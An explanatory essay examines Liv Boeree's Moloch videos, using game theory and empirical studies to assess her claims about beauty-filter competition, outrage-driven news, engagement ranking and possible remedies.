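# Liv Boeree's Moloch videos on beauty filters, news media and competition

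## The videos and what Boeree means by Moloch

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player. She earned a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics from the University of Manchester. She won a European Poker Tour main event in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet in 2017, and stopped playing professionally in 2019. In 2014 she and fellow player Igor Kurganov co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a nonprofit that has raised more than $14 million for charities it considers especially effective.

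Liv Boeree's YouTube videos portray unhealthy competition as Moloch, a demon in costume. She uses the name for competition in which each party gives up something it values in order to win and all end up worse off. *Moloch: The Beauty Wars* applies the idea to Instagram beauty filters, which make faces in photos and videos look more attractive. *Moloch: The Media Wars* applies it to news and the contest for attention. In a 91-minute conversation, Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, a research group on catastrophic risks, extend it to artificial intelligence. This account of the films' argument relies on interviews in which Boeree explained them at length, not on their scripts.

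### Making and release

*The Beauty Wars* dates from around the autumn of 2021. In *Liv Boeree*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree said that this first video was nearly a year old and that she had been working on the series for a year and a half. She hoped to release the second, which she then called "the Attention Wars", in about a month. It was out under its present title by about 30 March 2023, when Boeree (2023) listed both films as further viewing in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, her conversation with Schmachtenberger.

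Boeree speaks of the films as her own project and has said that she never ran a team of more than three people. The podcast that grew out of the series, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, credits Luca de Vico as producer and, on some episodes, Jackson Page as editor, but those credits don't show who worked on the films. Boeree described an episode made with Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle as the channel's first paid partnership, which suggests that no sponsor paid for the earlier videos.

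Boeree drew on the blogger Scott Alexander and on Schmachtenberger. Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" moved her to start making videos on the subject. She told Fridman that Moloch is a "generator function" of existential risk, meaning an underlying process that produces many different catastrophic risks, and immediately credited the phrase to Schmachtenberger. Later in the interview, she also credited him with the distinction between complicated systems, which can be taken apart and reassembled, and complex systems, which cannot.

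### Where the name comes from

Boeree traces Moloch to a legend about a cult obsessed with war that sacrificed its children to a god of that name in return for military power. She places the cult among the Canaanites and Carthaginians, is vague about the century, and says that nobody knows whether it existed. Scholars also disagree about Moloch, and some read the Hebrew word as the name of a type of sacrifice rather than a god. The history matters less to her argument than the bargain, in which people give up what they love most to gain an edge over their rivals.

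Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) set the bargain in a factory. Its hero, who lives comfortably in a futuristic city, goes underground and finds workers losing their lives to operate the machine that runs the city. In a vision, he sees the machine as Moloch. Allen Ginsberg later made Moloch a refrain of his poem "Howl". Boeree dates the poem to the 1960s, but it was published in 1956. Many readers interpret Ginsberg's Moloch as capitalism, which Boeree finds understandable.

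Alexander's essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014, gave the name its present meaning. He read Ginsberg's poem as a description of what happens when competition goes wrong, and Boeree credits him as the first to describe Moloch in terms of game theory, the study of decisions in competitive situations. She summarizes his Moloch as the god of multipolar traps. In a multipolar trap, each of many competitors gains from using a harmful tactic, so all adopt it and all lose.

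Boeree took the mechanism from Alexander almost unchanged. Her own contribution is mostly presentation. She added a character in red and black who cares only about winning, the phrase "god of unhealthy competition", and the label "Moloch trap" in place of the technical term. Her one substantive change was to extend the definition to include the mindset that starts the process. She explained in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023) that it often takes a few people selfish enough to make the first harmful move. This is somewhat in tension with the claim that the fault lies in the game and not in the players, and she does not fully reconcile the two.

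### The stadium and the lake

Boeree's favourite illustration is a football stadium where everyone is sitting down with a decent view. Someone near the front stands up to see better. The people behind can no longer see, so they stand too, just to get back the view they had. This continues row by row until the whole crowd is standing. In the version she gives in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, it is then too noisy for anyone to organise sitting back down, so the crowd watches the rest of the show with tired legs and no better view. Each person chose correctly given what the others were doing.

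The stadium example conveys the feel of a trap very well, but it is imperfect because people who stand block the view only of those behind them. Nobody blocks the view of a spectator in the front row, and for that person the better view from standing may be worth the sore legs. The claim that everybody ends up worse off is therefore true of most of the crowd, but possibly not of the person who stood first.

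Boeree takes an example from the literature that fits the definition more closely. Fish farms share a lake, and each pollutes it unless the owner pays for a filter. To use invented figures, suppose there are a hundred farms, a filter costs $300 a month, and every unfiltered farm costs each farm on the lake $5 a month in lost fish. An owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $5, whatever the other 99 owners do. But if all hundred switch off their filters, each saves $300 and loses $500. More generally, with *n* competitors, a restraint that costs *c*, and a harm *h* that each defector does to every competitor including itself, the trap exists when *h* < *c* < *nh*. If *c* is less than *h*, restraint pays for itself. If *c* is greater than *nh*, restraint costs more than the damage it prevents, and the competitors would not want it even if they could all agree.

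Boeree calls the polluted lake a poor Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Good intentions are not enough to escape it, because an owner who switches the filter back on alone pays $300 to recover $5. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither informs than if both do. A "race to the bottom" is the process by which competitors fall into the trap, matching one another's harmful tactics step by step. Boeree says that getting out takes some form of coordination, which the players lack while each acts alone.

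### Competition that is not Moloch

Boeree calls competition neutral and says that the incentives inside a contest decide how it turns out. Her standard example of healthy competition is the Olympics, where the number of medals is fixed, so one athlete's gain is another's loss, but billions of people enjoy the event. She told Clearer Thinking that rivalry between teams at the CERN laboratory also helped in the discovery of the Higgs boson. In her account, healthy competition differs from the unhealthy kind because it is aligned, meaning that the action that benefits the individual is also good for the whole.

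The host of that podcast, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that the Olympics have a doping problem, and Boeree agreed. The same contest can therefore be healthy or unhealthy depending on its incentives, which can lead athletes to train and develop their skills or to take drugs.

However, her vocabulary is ambiguous. In game theory, the "sum" in a zero-sum game covers only the players' payoffs. Boeree also counts effects on outsiders, so a chess game between friends becomes positive-sum if they learn something from it. She told Hear This Idea that she prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" partly because those words do not provoke "angry game theorists". But counting outsiders means that the same term covers two different situations, one where the competitors themselves all lose, as on the lake, and one where they benefit while harming others. If two factories save money by dumping waste into a river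 but draw no water from it, they harm the town downstream, not each other.

The difference affects who would support a rule that forces everyone to run a filter. Fish farmers caught in a real trap should welcome it, since each of them comes out ahead, but the factory owners can be expected to fight such a rule. So when someone says an industry is in the grip of Moloch, it matters which case they mean.

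Boeree does not attribute every harm to Moloch. She told Fridman that she excludes an asteroid on course for Earth because, although it threatens everyone, it did not result from competition. She also agreed with Greenberg that a serial killer does not belong, because Moloch concerns people who play by the rules of a badly designed game, not people who enjoy cruelty. She does include military arms races, deforestation and the burning of cheap, dirty fuel. On Clearer Thinking she said that Moloch is arguably the source of the world's biggest problems. Her narrower statement to Fridman, that it drives many but not all catastrophic risks, is easier to defend.

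### The charge of circularity

Moloch is bad by definition. If the word means competition that ends badly, then blaming Moloch for a bad result only repeats that the result was bad. Boeree leaves herself open to this objection. When Greenberg asked her what distinguishes Moloch from healthy competition, she said that judging an outcome good or bad is a matter for moral philosophy, and then appealed to the intuition that most people have about it.

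The best reply comes from the same interview, where Boeree and Greenberg worked out the conditions under which a trap forms. The harmful tactic brings a large reward and a small penalty, and players cannot see what their rivals are doing. They have no governing body or other mechanism of trust that would let them commit to restraint together, and there are many players, which makes agreement harder. An observer can check each condition without first deciding whether the outcome is bad.

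Doping illustrates the second condition. Boeree imagines a runner who thinks each opponent has only a 5% chance of cheating. Against 30 opponents, if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The runner can therefore conclude that the race is probably not clean without suspecting anyone in particular, which makes a first injection much easier to justify. Better testing changes that calculation even if the runner's character stays the same.

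The claim that a particular market is a Moloch trap can be tested. It implies that competitors who hold back lose ground, that most of them would accept a rule binding on everyone, and that their behaviour will change when detection or penalties change. But the name explains nothing unless the speaker also describes the incentives.

Boeree told Hear This Idea that Moloch is not a real demon and has no agency, and that she personifies blind economic forces because people remember stories. This seems sound as a teaching device, but a vivid villain may make the tedious work of finding out who gains what from which action feel unnecessary. As she acknowledges, traps also vary in strength. A country whose enemy is building nuclear weapons has far less room to refuse than someone deciding how to edit a photograph.

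### Win-Win and the unfinished series

Boeree told Fridman that after showing how Moloch works, she wanted to end the series with its opposite, a character called Win-Win. Win-Win, whose formal name is Omnia, is purple and turquoise in contrast to Moloch's red and black. It likes games and a limited amount of rivalry, knows how to contain that rivalry so that the side effects stay positive, and wants the game to continue more than it wants to win. Alexander's essay had already set a gentler god, Elua, against Moloch, but a mischievous adversary who enjoys competing fits Boeree's view of competition better than a purely peaceful one would.

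Boeree said she did not know how Win-Win was going to defeat anything. In the same interview she mentioned plans for a podcast of that name about "positive stuff", and she went on to launch it. The Schmachtenberger conversation shows the change of plan. Its original description, from March 2023, presented it as part of the series on Moloch. Win-Win with Liv Boeree's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023) later called it the first episode of the podcast and listed a TED talk on Moloch and AI beside the two films. The promised ending became a long run of interviews, which Boeree advertises as a way to help "defeat Moloch". One episode links to *The Media Wars* for listeners who need the concept explained.

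### Reception

The conversation has clearer audience figures than either film. A later, undated count recorded 265,987 views and about 7,500 likes. Ryan Hoover, founder of the website Product Hunt, recommended it on 3 April 2023 as worth hearing whether or not the listener shares the fears about AI expressed in it.

The best evidence of the films' reach is the number of people who asked Boeree to explain them. Fridman called the first one a great video. Rebel Wisdom, where Alexander Beiner interviewed her, and Bankless, in *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*, both directed their audiences to *The Beauty Wars*. The Bankless hosts, who cover cryptocurrency, said they invited her because of her teaching about Moloch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, followed with *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* on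 16 March 2023, and TRIGGERnometry released *How the Media Broke the World* on 6 December that year. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that strangers often email her proposals for solving Moloch, few of them workable.

These audiences were mostly sympathetic. Many of the hosts already knew Alexander's essay or worked on related problems, so the invitations show that the films spread well among people inclined to like them, but are poor evidence that they persuaded anyone else. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence, a commenter under *TED talk on Moloch and AI* accepted the framework and tried to refine it by asking how much a company's leaders would lose by no longer competing.

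The essay behind the films had drawn sharper criticism. In September 2021 the philosopher Tamler Sommers and the psychologist David Pizarro discussed it in Very Bad Wizards' *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords* and asked whether Alexander's picture of human nature ignores research by Joseph Henrich and Robert Frank on how culture and emotion sustain cooperation. The question applies to Boeree too, and she has since partly answered it. She told Hear This Idea that humans cooperate by default and evolved in tribes that punished the selfish, and that traps form when scarcity and short-term rewards are strong enough to overwhelm that habit.

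## Beauty filters as a contest nobody wins

Boeree chose beauty filters for her first film because she wanted to start small. The steps below follow her account of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

People who want to become famous on Instagram compete for likes, and attractive pictures win likes. Better make-up techniques helped for a while. Then filters arrived, which improve a face at the touch of a button with no drawback that viewers can see. Rivals start using them too so they don't fall behind. Once most pictures are filtered, viewers see filtered faces as normal, and an unfiltered face looks worse than it did before. Users end up with no advantage over one another and think less of their own faces.

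Boeree told Fridman that everyone now feels they have to use filters and that all of them end up worse off, but she broke off when she came to what filters do to the person using them. She then said that she had noticed the temptation herself while trying to grow her Instagram account, because she saw how good the filters made her look and knew that other people were using them. She has since stopped trying to grow the account. She described what people give up to stay competitive only as "your integrity or something else", so the claim about self-image needs another source.

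Later in the interview she hinted at another loss. She described beautiful things as those that can't be reduced to easy metrics, and gave the example of an ancient tree, whose beauty isn't in its fruit or the value of its timber. By that standard, a contest for likes damages beauty even if every contestant feels fine, though this is much harder to test.

### Two creators

Suppose two creators, Ana and Beth, share 10 units of attention equally. If only one of them uses a filter, she takes 2 units from the other. Using a filter also lowers a creator's self-regard by 1 unit. The first row of the table gives the resulting payoffs, and the other rows change the loss of self-regard. Where only one creator uses a filter, her payoff comes first.

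| Effect of the filter on its user | Neither filters | One filters | Both filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Costs nothing | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| Gives enjoyment worth 1 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

In the first row, if Beth does not filter, Ana gets 6 by filtering and 5 by holding back. If Beth does filter, Ana gets 4 by filtering and 3 by holding back. Ana gains 1 by filtering either way, and so does Beth, so both filter and both get 4. Together they still have 10 units of attention, but both have lost self-regard. In general, if a filter wins *s* units of attention and lowers self-regard by *c*, the trap exists when *c* is above zero but below *s*. If *c* were more than 2 here, neither would filter.

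If filters have no downside, both still use them, but each ends up back at 5. The race is then pointless but harmless. If they enjoy using filters, both end up better off and there is nothing to fix.

The example leaves out how filters raise the standard for what a normal face looks like. Suppose a filter doesn't harm its user, but each filtered picture lowers the self-regard of the rival who sees it by 1 unit. Both creators still filter, and both end up with 4 again. Either harm, from using a filter or from seeing other people's filtered pictures, is enough to create the trap.

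### Do filters make people more attractive?

Beauty filters make people look much more attractive to others. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a popular beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and asked 2,748 participants to rate the faces' attractiveness on a seven-point scale. Each participant rated ten pictures and never saw the same person both with and without the filter. The researchers did not tell them that half of the pictures were filtered. The median rating rose for 96.1% of the faces and fell for none. The average rating rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the share of faces scoring at least 5 rose from about 17% to about 75%. Participants also judged the filtered faces to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

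The study strongly supports the claim that filters raise attractiveness, though a high rating from a participant is not the same as a like on Instagram. The results also complicate the idea that nobody wins, because faces with low initial ratings gained the most and the spread of ratings narrowed. If everyone filters, a creator with ordinary looks may benefit, while someone whose natural looks used to set her apart may lose some of that advantage.

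The claim that filters have no visible downside is less secure. In McGill's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025), researchers edited portraits of 60 women in steps, producing 300 images, and randomly labelled half as edited. Their results suggest that people who use editing apps look more attractive but seem less enjoyable to be with. Gulati and colleagues instead found that filters made people seem more sociable, perhaps because their participants did not know about the filter.

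If so, realism matters a great deal. TikTok's Bold Glamour filter, released in early 2023, drew attention because it did not glitch or look like a layer on top of the face, as older filters often did. *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that measured the filter's edits and found them subtle, specific and often in line with the aims of common cosmetic procedures. The artist and professor Memo Akten called the filter "psychological warfare & pure evil", according to Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's confidence-destroying Bold Glamour filter is the logical product of platforms*. But OPB's *Does the 'Bold Glamour' filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023) reported that many people commenting on one woman's video preferred her without it.

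Filters are common. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, cites work by Rosalind Gill in which 90% of young women reported using filters on their photos before posting them. Filters also change faces in similar ways. Swinburne's *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery* (2025) reports that Instagram filters share a "digital beauty template" that favours white beauty standards. Neither finding proves that viewers now expect more of an ordinary face. Proving that would require evidence that comparable viewers rate the same unfiltered faces lower than they did before filters spread.

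### What filters do to the people who use them

People who often edit their selfies tend to be less satisfied with their bodies, but this could be because dissatisfied people use filters more. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* reports that anxiety about appearance and efforts to manage one's appearance are each associated with the other at later times.

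An experiment by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz gives better evidence of cause. They randomly assigned 187 adults, mostly women and on average 36 years old, to one of three groups (Dolan, 2025, *Social self-comparison*). One group applied a face-slimming filter to their own image, another watched a video of someone else using it, and a control group used a filter that only added a blue tint. Those who slimmed their own faces then reported more dysmorphic (distorted and unhappy) thoughts about their looks and a stronger desire to lose weight. They also treated appearance as more central to who they are. Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker.

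This is stronger evidence that filters harm the people who use them than that they harm the rivals who look on. But the researchers tested only one filter, which they chose themselves, and measured its effect immediately. The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it is as large for teenagers who grew up with filters and pick their own.

The wider literature is limited. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, searched two databases for research on AI-enhanced images of the self, including filters and avatars. They found 624 records, including duplicates, but only eight studies met their criteria. None of the eight directly measured positive body image, such as appreciation of one's own body. Researchers have mostly looked for harm, so we can learn little from their results about how many people use filters happily.

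### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

The closest thing to a direct test of a trap concerns whole platforms. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how US college students value TikTok and Instagram. They recruited students in the summer of 2023, and their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, according to an earlier draft (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024).

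Each user first made a series of choices that revealed the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students stayed on. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student picked for the study would get it only if it exceeded their price. Overstating their price could not raise the payment and might lose them a deal they would have liked. Next, students named a price assuming the researchers had also asked every other participant at their university to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating all participating students' accounts, including their own, and showed what they would pay or need to be paid for the joint shutdown.

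| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24, because they would pay $24 to remove TikTok from campus. Quitting while everyone else stayed would cost them another $55 and put them at −$79. So they stay, although they would rather be at zero. This is the same pattern as the two creators' 4, 3 and 5.

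The result is weaker for Instagram, which is Boeree's subject. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, so the average is below zero because a minority strongly dislike it. Instagram did worse than TikTok, however, on a plain survey question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform.

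The researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps, and students put a large positive value on keeping them, so the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies is unlikely to have produced the negative figures. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok named fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

The study has some weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who refused were less likely to want the platform gone. The joint shutdown depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, which never happened. The researchers concede that their instructions came close to deception. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

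Above all, the experiment provides no direct evidence about filters. A student who would pay to close Instagram might like filters but resent the time the app takes up or worry about missing friends' news. A proper test of *The Beauty Wars* would use the same method on filters alone. If Boeree's argument is right, creators would demand payment to give up filters while their rivals kept them, but would pay for everyone to give them up.

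### Objections

Many people use filters for play or self-expression, and the bottom row of the creators' table may be the right one for them. This objection is sound for dog ears and cartoon faces, which are not meant to look natural. It is weaker for filters that enlarge the eyes and slim the jaw, though people may enjoy those too, and researchers have hardly measured that enjoyment. The same filter can be fun for one user and a burden for another, so the size of the trap depends on how many people are in each group.

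Contests over beauty are much older than software, which Boeree accepts, since her own account starts with make-up. The main difference is that make-up takes skill, time and money, while a filter takes one tap and can change the apparent shape of the face. In Fortune's *TikTokers are right to be horrified by the new Bold Glamour filter* (2023), the writer Sophia Smith Galer compares the result to what people see in cinema and argues that "filter" is no longer the right word. People can also wear make-up to work or to dinner, whereas a filtered face exists only on the screen, and they have to meet others without it. These differences make the older contest a poor guide to how harmful the new one is, but its long history suggests that a ban on filters would not end the competition over looks.

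The objection about platforms is more serious. If they profit while users lose, not everyone ends up worse off. Boeree told Fridman that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Instagram's owner Meta, is "at the mercy of this, like everyone else". Platforms do have rivals, but they also set the rules under which creators compete. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away, and give the example of TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. Users may well be trapped in competition with one another, but the platform is more like the factories upstream of the town, which gain at other people's expense.

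### Can rules end the contest?

Boeree has "top-down" coordination in mind, as she told Fridman, and the creators' example shows why voluntary restraint is fragile. If Ana and Beth both promise not to filter, each can still raise her payoff from 5 to 6 by breaking the promise. In March 2023 the beauty brand Dove asked people to post videos of themselves turning their backs on Bold Glamour, as The Drum's *Dove takes crusade against unrealistic beauty filters into TikTok* (2023) reported. A hashtag can spread disapproval, but it doesn't penalise people who keep filtering. Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar problem with leaving platforms. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when they knew that the researchers had asked the others to leave too, so a pact to leave would probably need enforcement.

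TikTok labels videos made with filters like Bold Glamour, a spokesperson told OPB. If a label made viewers discount the filtered face, so that filtering brought in less than 1 unit of attention instead of 2, neither creator would gain by filtering. The McGill researchers warn that labels could have unintended social consequences for the people pictured. That worry is fair, but a label can discourage filtering only if the person who filters loses something.

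In November 2024 TikTok announced that it would stop users under 18 from applying effects that alter their features in ways make-up cannot, such as bigger eyes or plumper lips. It exempted comic effects, which is a reasonable way to separate play from competition. But the rule covers only some of the people competing. If it applies to Ana and not Beth, Ana's payoff falls from 4 to 3 and Beth's rises from 4 to 6. Teenagers who compete only with one another should benefit if TikTok knows their real ages, but those who compare themselves with adult creators may feel further behind.

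Meta went further in one respect when it closed its platform for third-party effects in January 2025. The closure removed filters by outside designers and brands from Instagram but left Meta's own effects in place. Meta presented it as a change of business priorities, not as a measure to protect body image. Users can still retouch a picture in another app before uploading it, which makes the editing harder for Instagram to detect and label. There is no good before-and-after evidence that the closure eased the pressure on anyone.

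Another approach is to reduce the harm without changing the contest. *The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation* (2026) reports an experiment with 265 women, averaging about 21 years old, in which posts that paired an idealised image with an unedited one improved how the women felt about their bodies. Ana and Beth would still have the same reason to use filters, but doing so might harm them less.

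## News, outrage and the contest for attention

News outlets compete for people's time and reactions much as creators on Instagram compete for likes. In *The Media Wars*, Boeree argues that this competition leaves the public unable to agree on basic facts.

### From advertising to a divided public

Boeree described the film on the Lex Fridman Podcast while she was still making it. She said that everyone in the media optimises for engagement to win a share of the "attention pie", and that only Moloch benefits in the end, because the information ecosystem is breaking down. The argument's starting point, competition for engagement, and its conclusion, the loss of shared facts, come from this description, but the steps between them come from her wider remarks in interviews.

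Boeree told Fridman that the people who built the internet wanted it to be open and free but still had bills to pay, so they turned to advertisers. Advertisers pay for views, and each click produces more of them. Platforms therefore earn more when people keep refreshing their feeds, and both influencers and newspapers want their stories to go viral. She told Clearer Thinking that the internet made this contest fiercer by letting anyone act as a journalist, whereas news had previously come from a few large companies.

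A post goes viral only if people respond to it, such as by commenting or reposting. Boeree argues that anger is the best emotion for prompting this because it is active and stirs up tribal loyalty, whereas people who feel fear or disgust tend to turn away. Posts that provoke anger therefore spread further, and the outlets and influencers who publish them outcompete those who don't.

Boeree credits Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, with this account of how the quarrels spread beyond Twitter. Twitter's algorithm amplifies the angriest and most divisive people, journalists on Twitter draw their stories from what they see there, and millions of people who have never used the site then read or watch those stories. Boeree says the extreme left and the extreme right now "literally live in different worlds" in their minds.

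Boeree thinks few participants intend the damage, because most are only trying to keep their own operation going. She adds that propagandists and bot networks manipulate people on purpose. The propagandists fall outside the Moloch trap in its strict sense, since they want the damage.

Some evidence supports the step about journalists. In *Twitter's influence on news judgment* (2020), Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux ran an experiment with 212 working US journalists. Those who used Twitter routinely in their reporting judged tweets to be as newsworthy as headlines that appeared to come from the Associated Press. This doesn't prove that they favour the angriest tweets. But *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points to another incentive, because journalists whose negative articles get more shares have a reason to write more of them.

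### Anger, fear and disgust

Boeree told Fridman that studies support her claim about emotions, but did not name any. The best-known study of news, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. About 20% reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. Raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for the emotions they evoked, and the analysis controlled for other influences, such as how long an article was displayed prominently.

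An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average was 34% more likely to make the list, the same increase as from an extra 2.9 hours as the lead story. Anxiety raised the chance by 21% and sadness lowered it by 16%. Disgust had no significant effect, though few *Times* articles provoke much of it.

Berger and Milkman explain the pattern by arousal, arguing that anger and anxiety stir people to act while sadness makes them passive. To test this, they gave 45 people one of two versions of a story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. Those who read the more infuriating version rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the others.

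The *Times* data come from an earlier period, when readers mostly shared articles with friends and relatives and no engagement algorithm determined which strangers would see those articles next.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues studied what people click on rather than what they share. Their data came from Upworthy, a website that grew very quickly by randomly showing visitors different headlines for the same story and comparing the clicks. They analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Because the headlines in each experiment led to the same story, the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording.

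Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39% to only about 1.42%. The gain is small, but editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, so the gloomier ones had many chances to be chosen. Upworthy had this incentive even though it marketed itself as a positive outlet.

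The table compares the two studies with Boeree's claim. Each figure is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion. The effect sizes can't be compared across columns, because getting onto a list of popular articles is a very different outcome from a single click.

| Emotion | Boeree's claim | Chance of making the *Times* list | Odds of a click on Upworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Spreads best | +34% | No clear effect |
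| Fear or anxiety | People withdraw | +21% | −0.7% |
| Disgust | People withdraw | No significant effect | Not in the main analysis |
| Sadness | No specific claim | −16% | +0.7% |

Neither study supports both halves of her claim. Among *Times* readers, anger increased sharing the most, but anxiety increased it too. On Upworthy, words associated with fear reduced clicks, as she would expect, but words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people consider their reputation and their group when they share a story, whereas clicking is private.

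Boeree was talking about comments and reposts, so the *Times* result tests her claim more directly than the Upworthy result does. The Upworthy analysis also counted emotional words, so it could miss headlines that enrage readers without using angry words. In an exploratory analysis, combinations of emotions such as outrage and disapproval did attract more clicks. Overall, the evidence supports her on anger and sharing and contradicts her on fear and sharing, but there is very little evidence about disgust.

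The Upworthy data may also show an effect of the race to the bottom. Click rates fell as the site aged, perhaps because its style of headline worked best while it was new. Such a race would cause that decline as rivals copied the style, but readers could also have tired of it without any rivals.

### What ranking adds

To find out how much anger ranking adds to what people would see anyway, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm chose for each person with the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, against 38%.

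Twitter's users were already following angry accounts, and the algorithm made their political feeds angrier. They slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but not the political ones, which made them feel worse about their political opponents. This is good evidence for Boeree's view that what people react to can differ from what they want.

Changing how a social media feed ranks posts can change its users' political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), an experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. Over ten days, seeing fewer of these posts made people's feelings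 towards the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the United States. The shift is still small, and nobody knows whether it would last.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and longer experiment, in which they assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on increased engagement, so a platform that gave it up would probably lose some engagement. It also moved people's political opinions to the right, but did not significantly change how they felt about the other party. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news organisations.

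These results fit the start of Boeree's causal chain better than its end. Engagement ranking favours anger, and platforms gain from using it, but the evidence that it makes Americans hate one another is mixed. If ranking pushes news organisations down the feed, its effect on where people get their facts may be more important.

### Would subscriptions help?

Boeree told Fridman that she would probably switch social media off if she had a button for it. As a practical step, she suggested that platforms charge for subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same whether they visit once a month or 500 times, so the platform no longer has a reason to make its algorithm as addictive as possible.

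She is right that extra visits from a subscriber earn the company nothing, but she leaves out cancellations. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. If angrier coverage reduces cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $250. The company still needs people to visit often enough to think the fee worthwhile.

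Subscriptions don't necessarily favour balanced news either. An outlet funded by advertising often wants a broad audience, while one funded by subscribers can survive on a smaller group who want their views confirmed. Fox News gets much of its income from fees included in cable subscribers' bills, which hasn't made it less partisan. The *New York Times* gained 276,000 digital news subscriptions in the last quarter of 2016, around Donald Trump's election, its best quarter since 2011. Paywalls also leave people who can't or won't pay with free outlets funded by advertising.

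X has combined subscriptions with advertising. It sells monthly tiers that give members' replies more prominence. In July 2023 it began giving eligible subscribers a share of the revenue from adverts shown in the replies to their posts. A post that starts a fight attracts replies, so the scheme could reward the behaviour Boeree wants to discourage. In October 2024 X announced that it would base payments on engagement from paying members instead. This made the payments less dependent on advertising, but they still depended on engagement. X's experience suggests that what a platform rewards matters as much as who pays, though it is not a fair test of a service funded only by subscriptions.

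Another approach is to rank posts by what people say they value. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg suggested occasionally asking users how they felt about the last few minutes. Boeree first thought that worse platforms would outcompete any that did this, though she hoped users would come to reward the ones that tried. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility but might reinforce echo chambers. This approach seems more promising than subscriptions alone because it changes what the algorithm optimizes.

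Boeree's usual way out of a trap is a rule that binds every competitor. Such a rule is riskier for news outlets than in the polluted lake example, because a regulator with the power to make the news calmer could also suppress reporting that ought to make people angry. Boeree acknowledged the general danger when she told Fridman that full centralisation risks tyranny, while full decentralisation leaves people unable to coordinate even in a pandemic. She told Clearer Thinking that persuading the media to give up clickbait and redesigning the whole system both seemed "equally impossible, frankly".

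### Can good things go viral?

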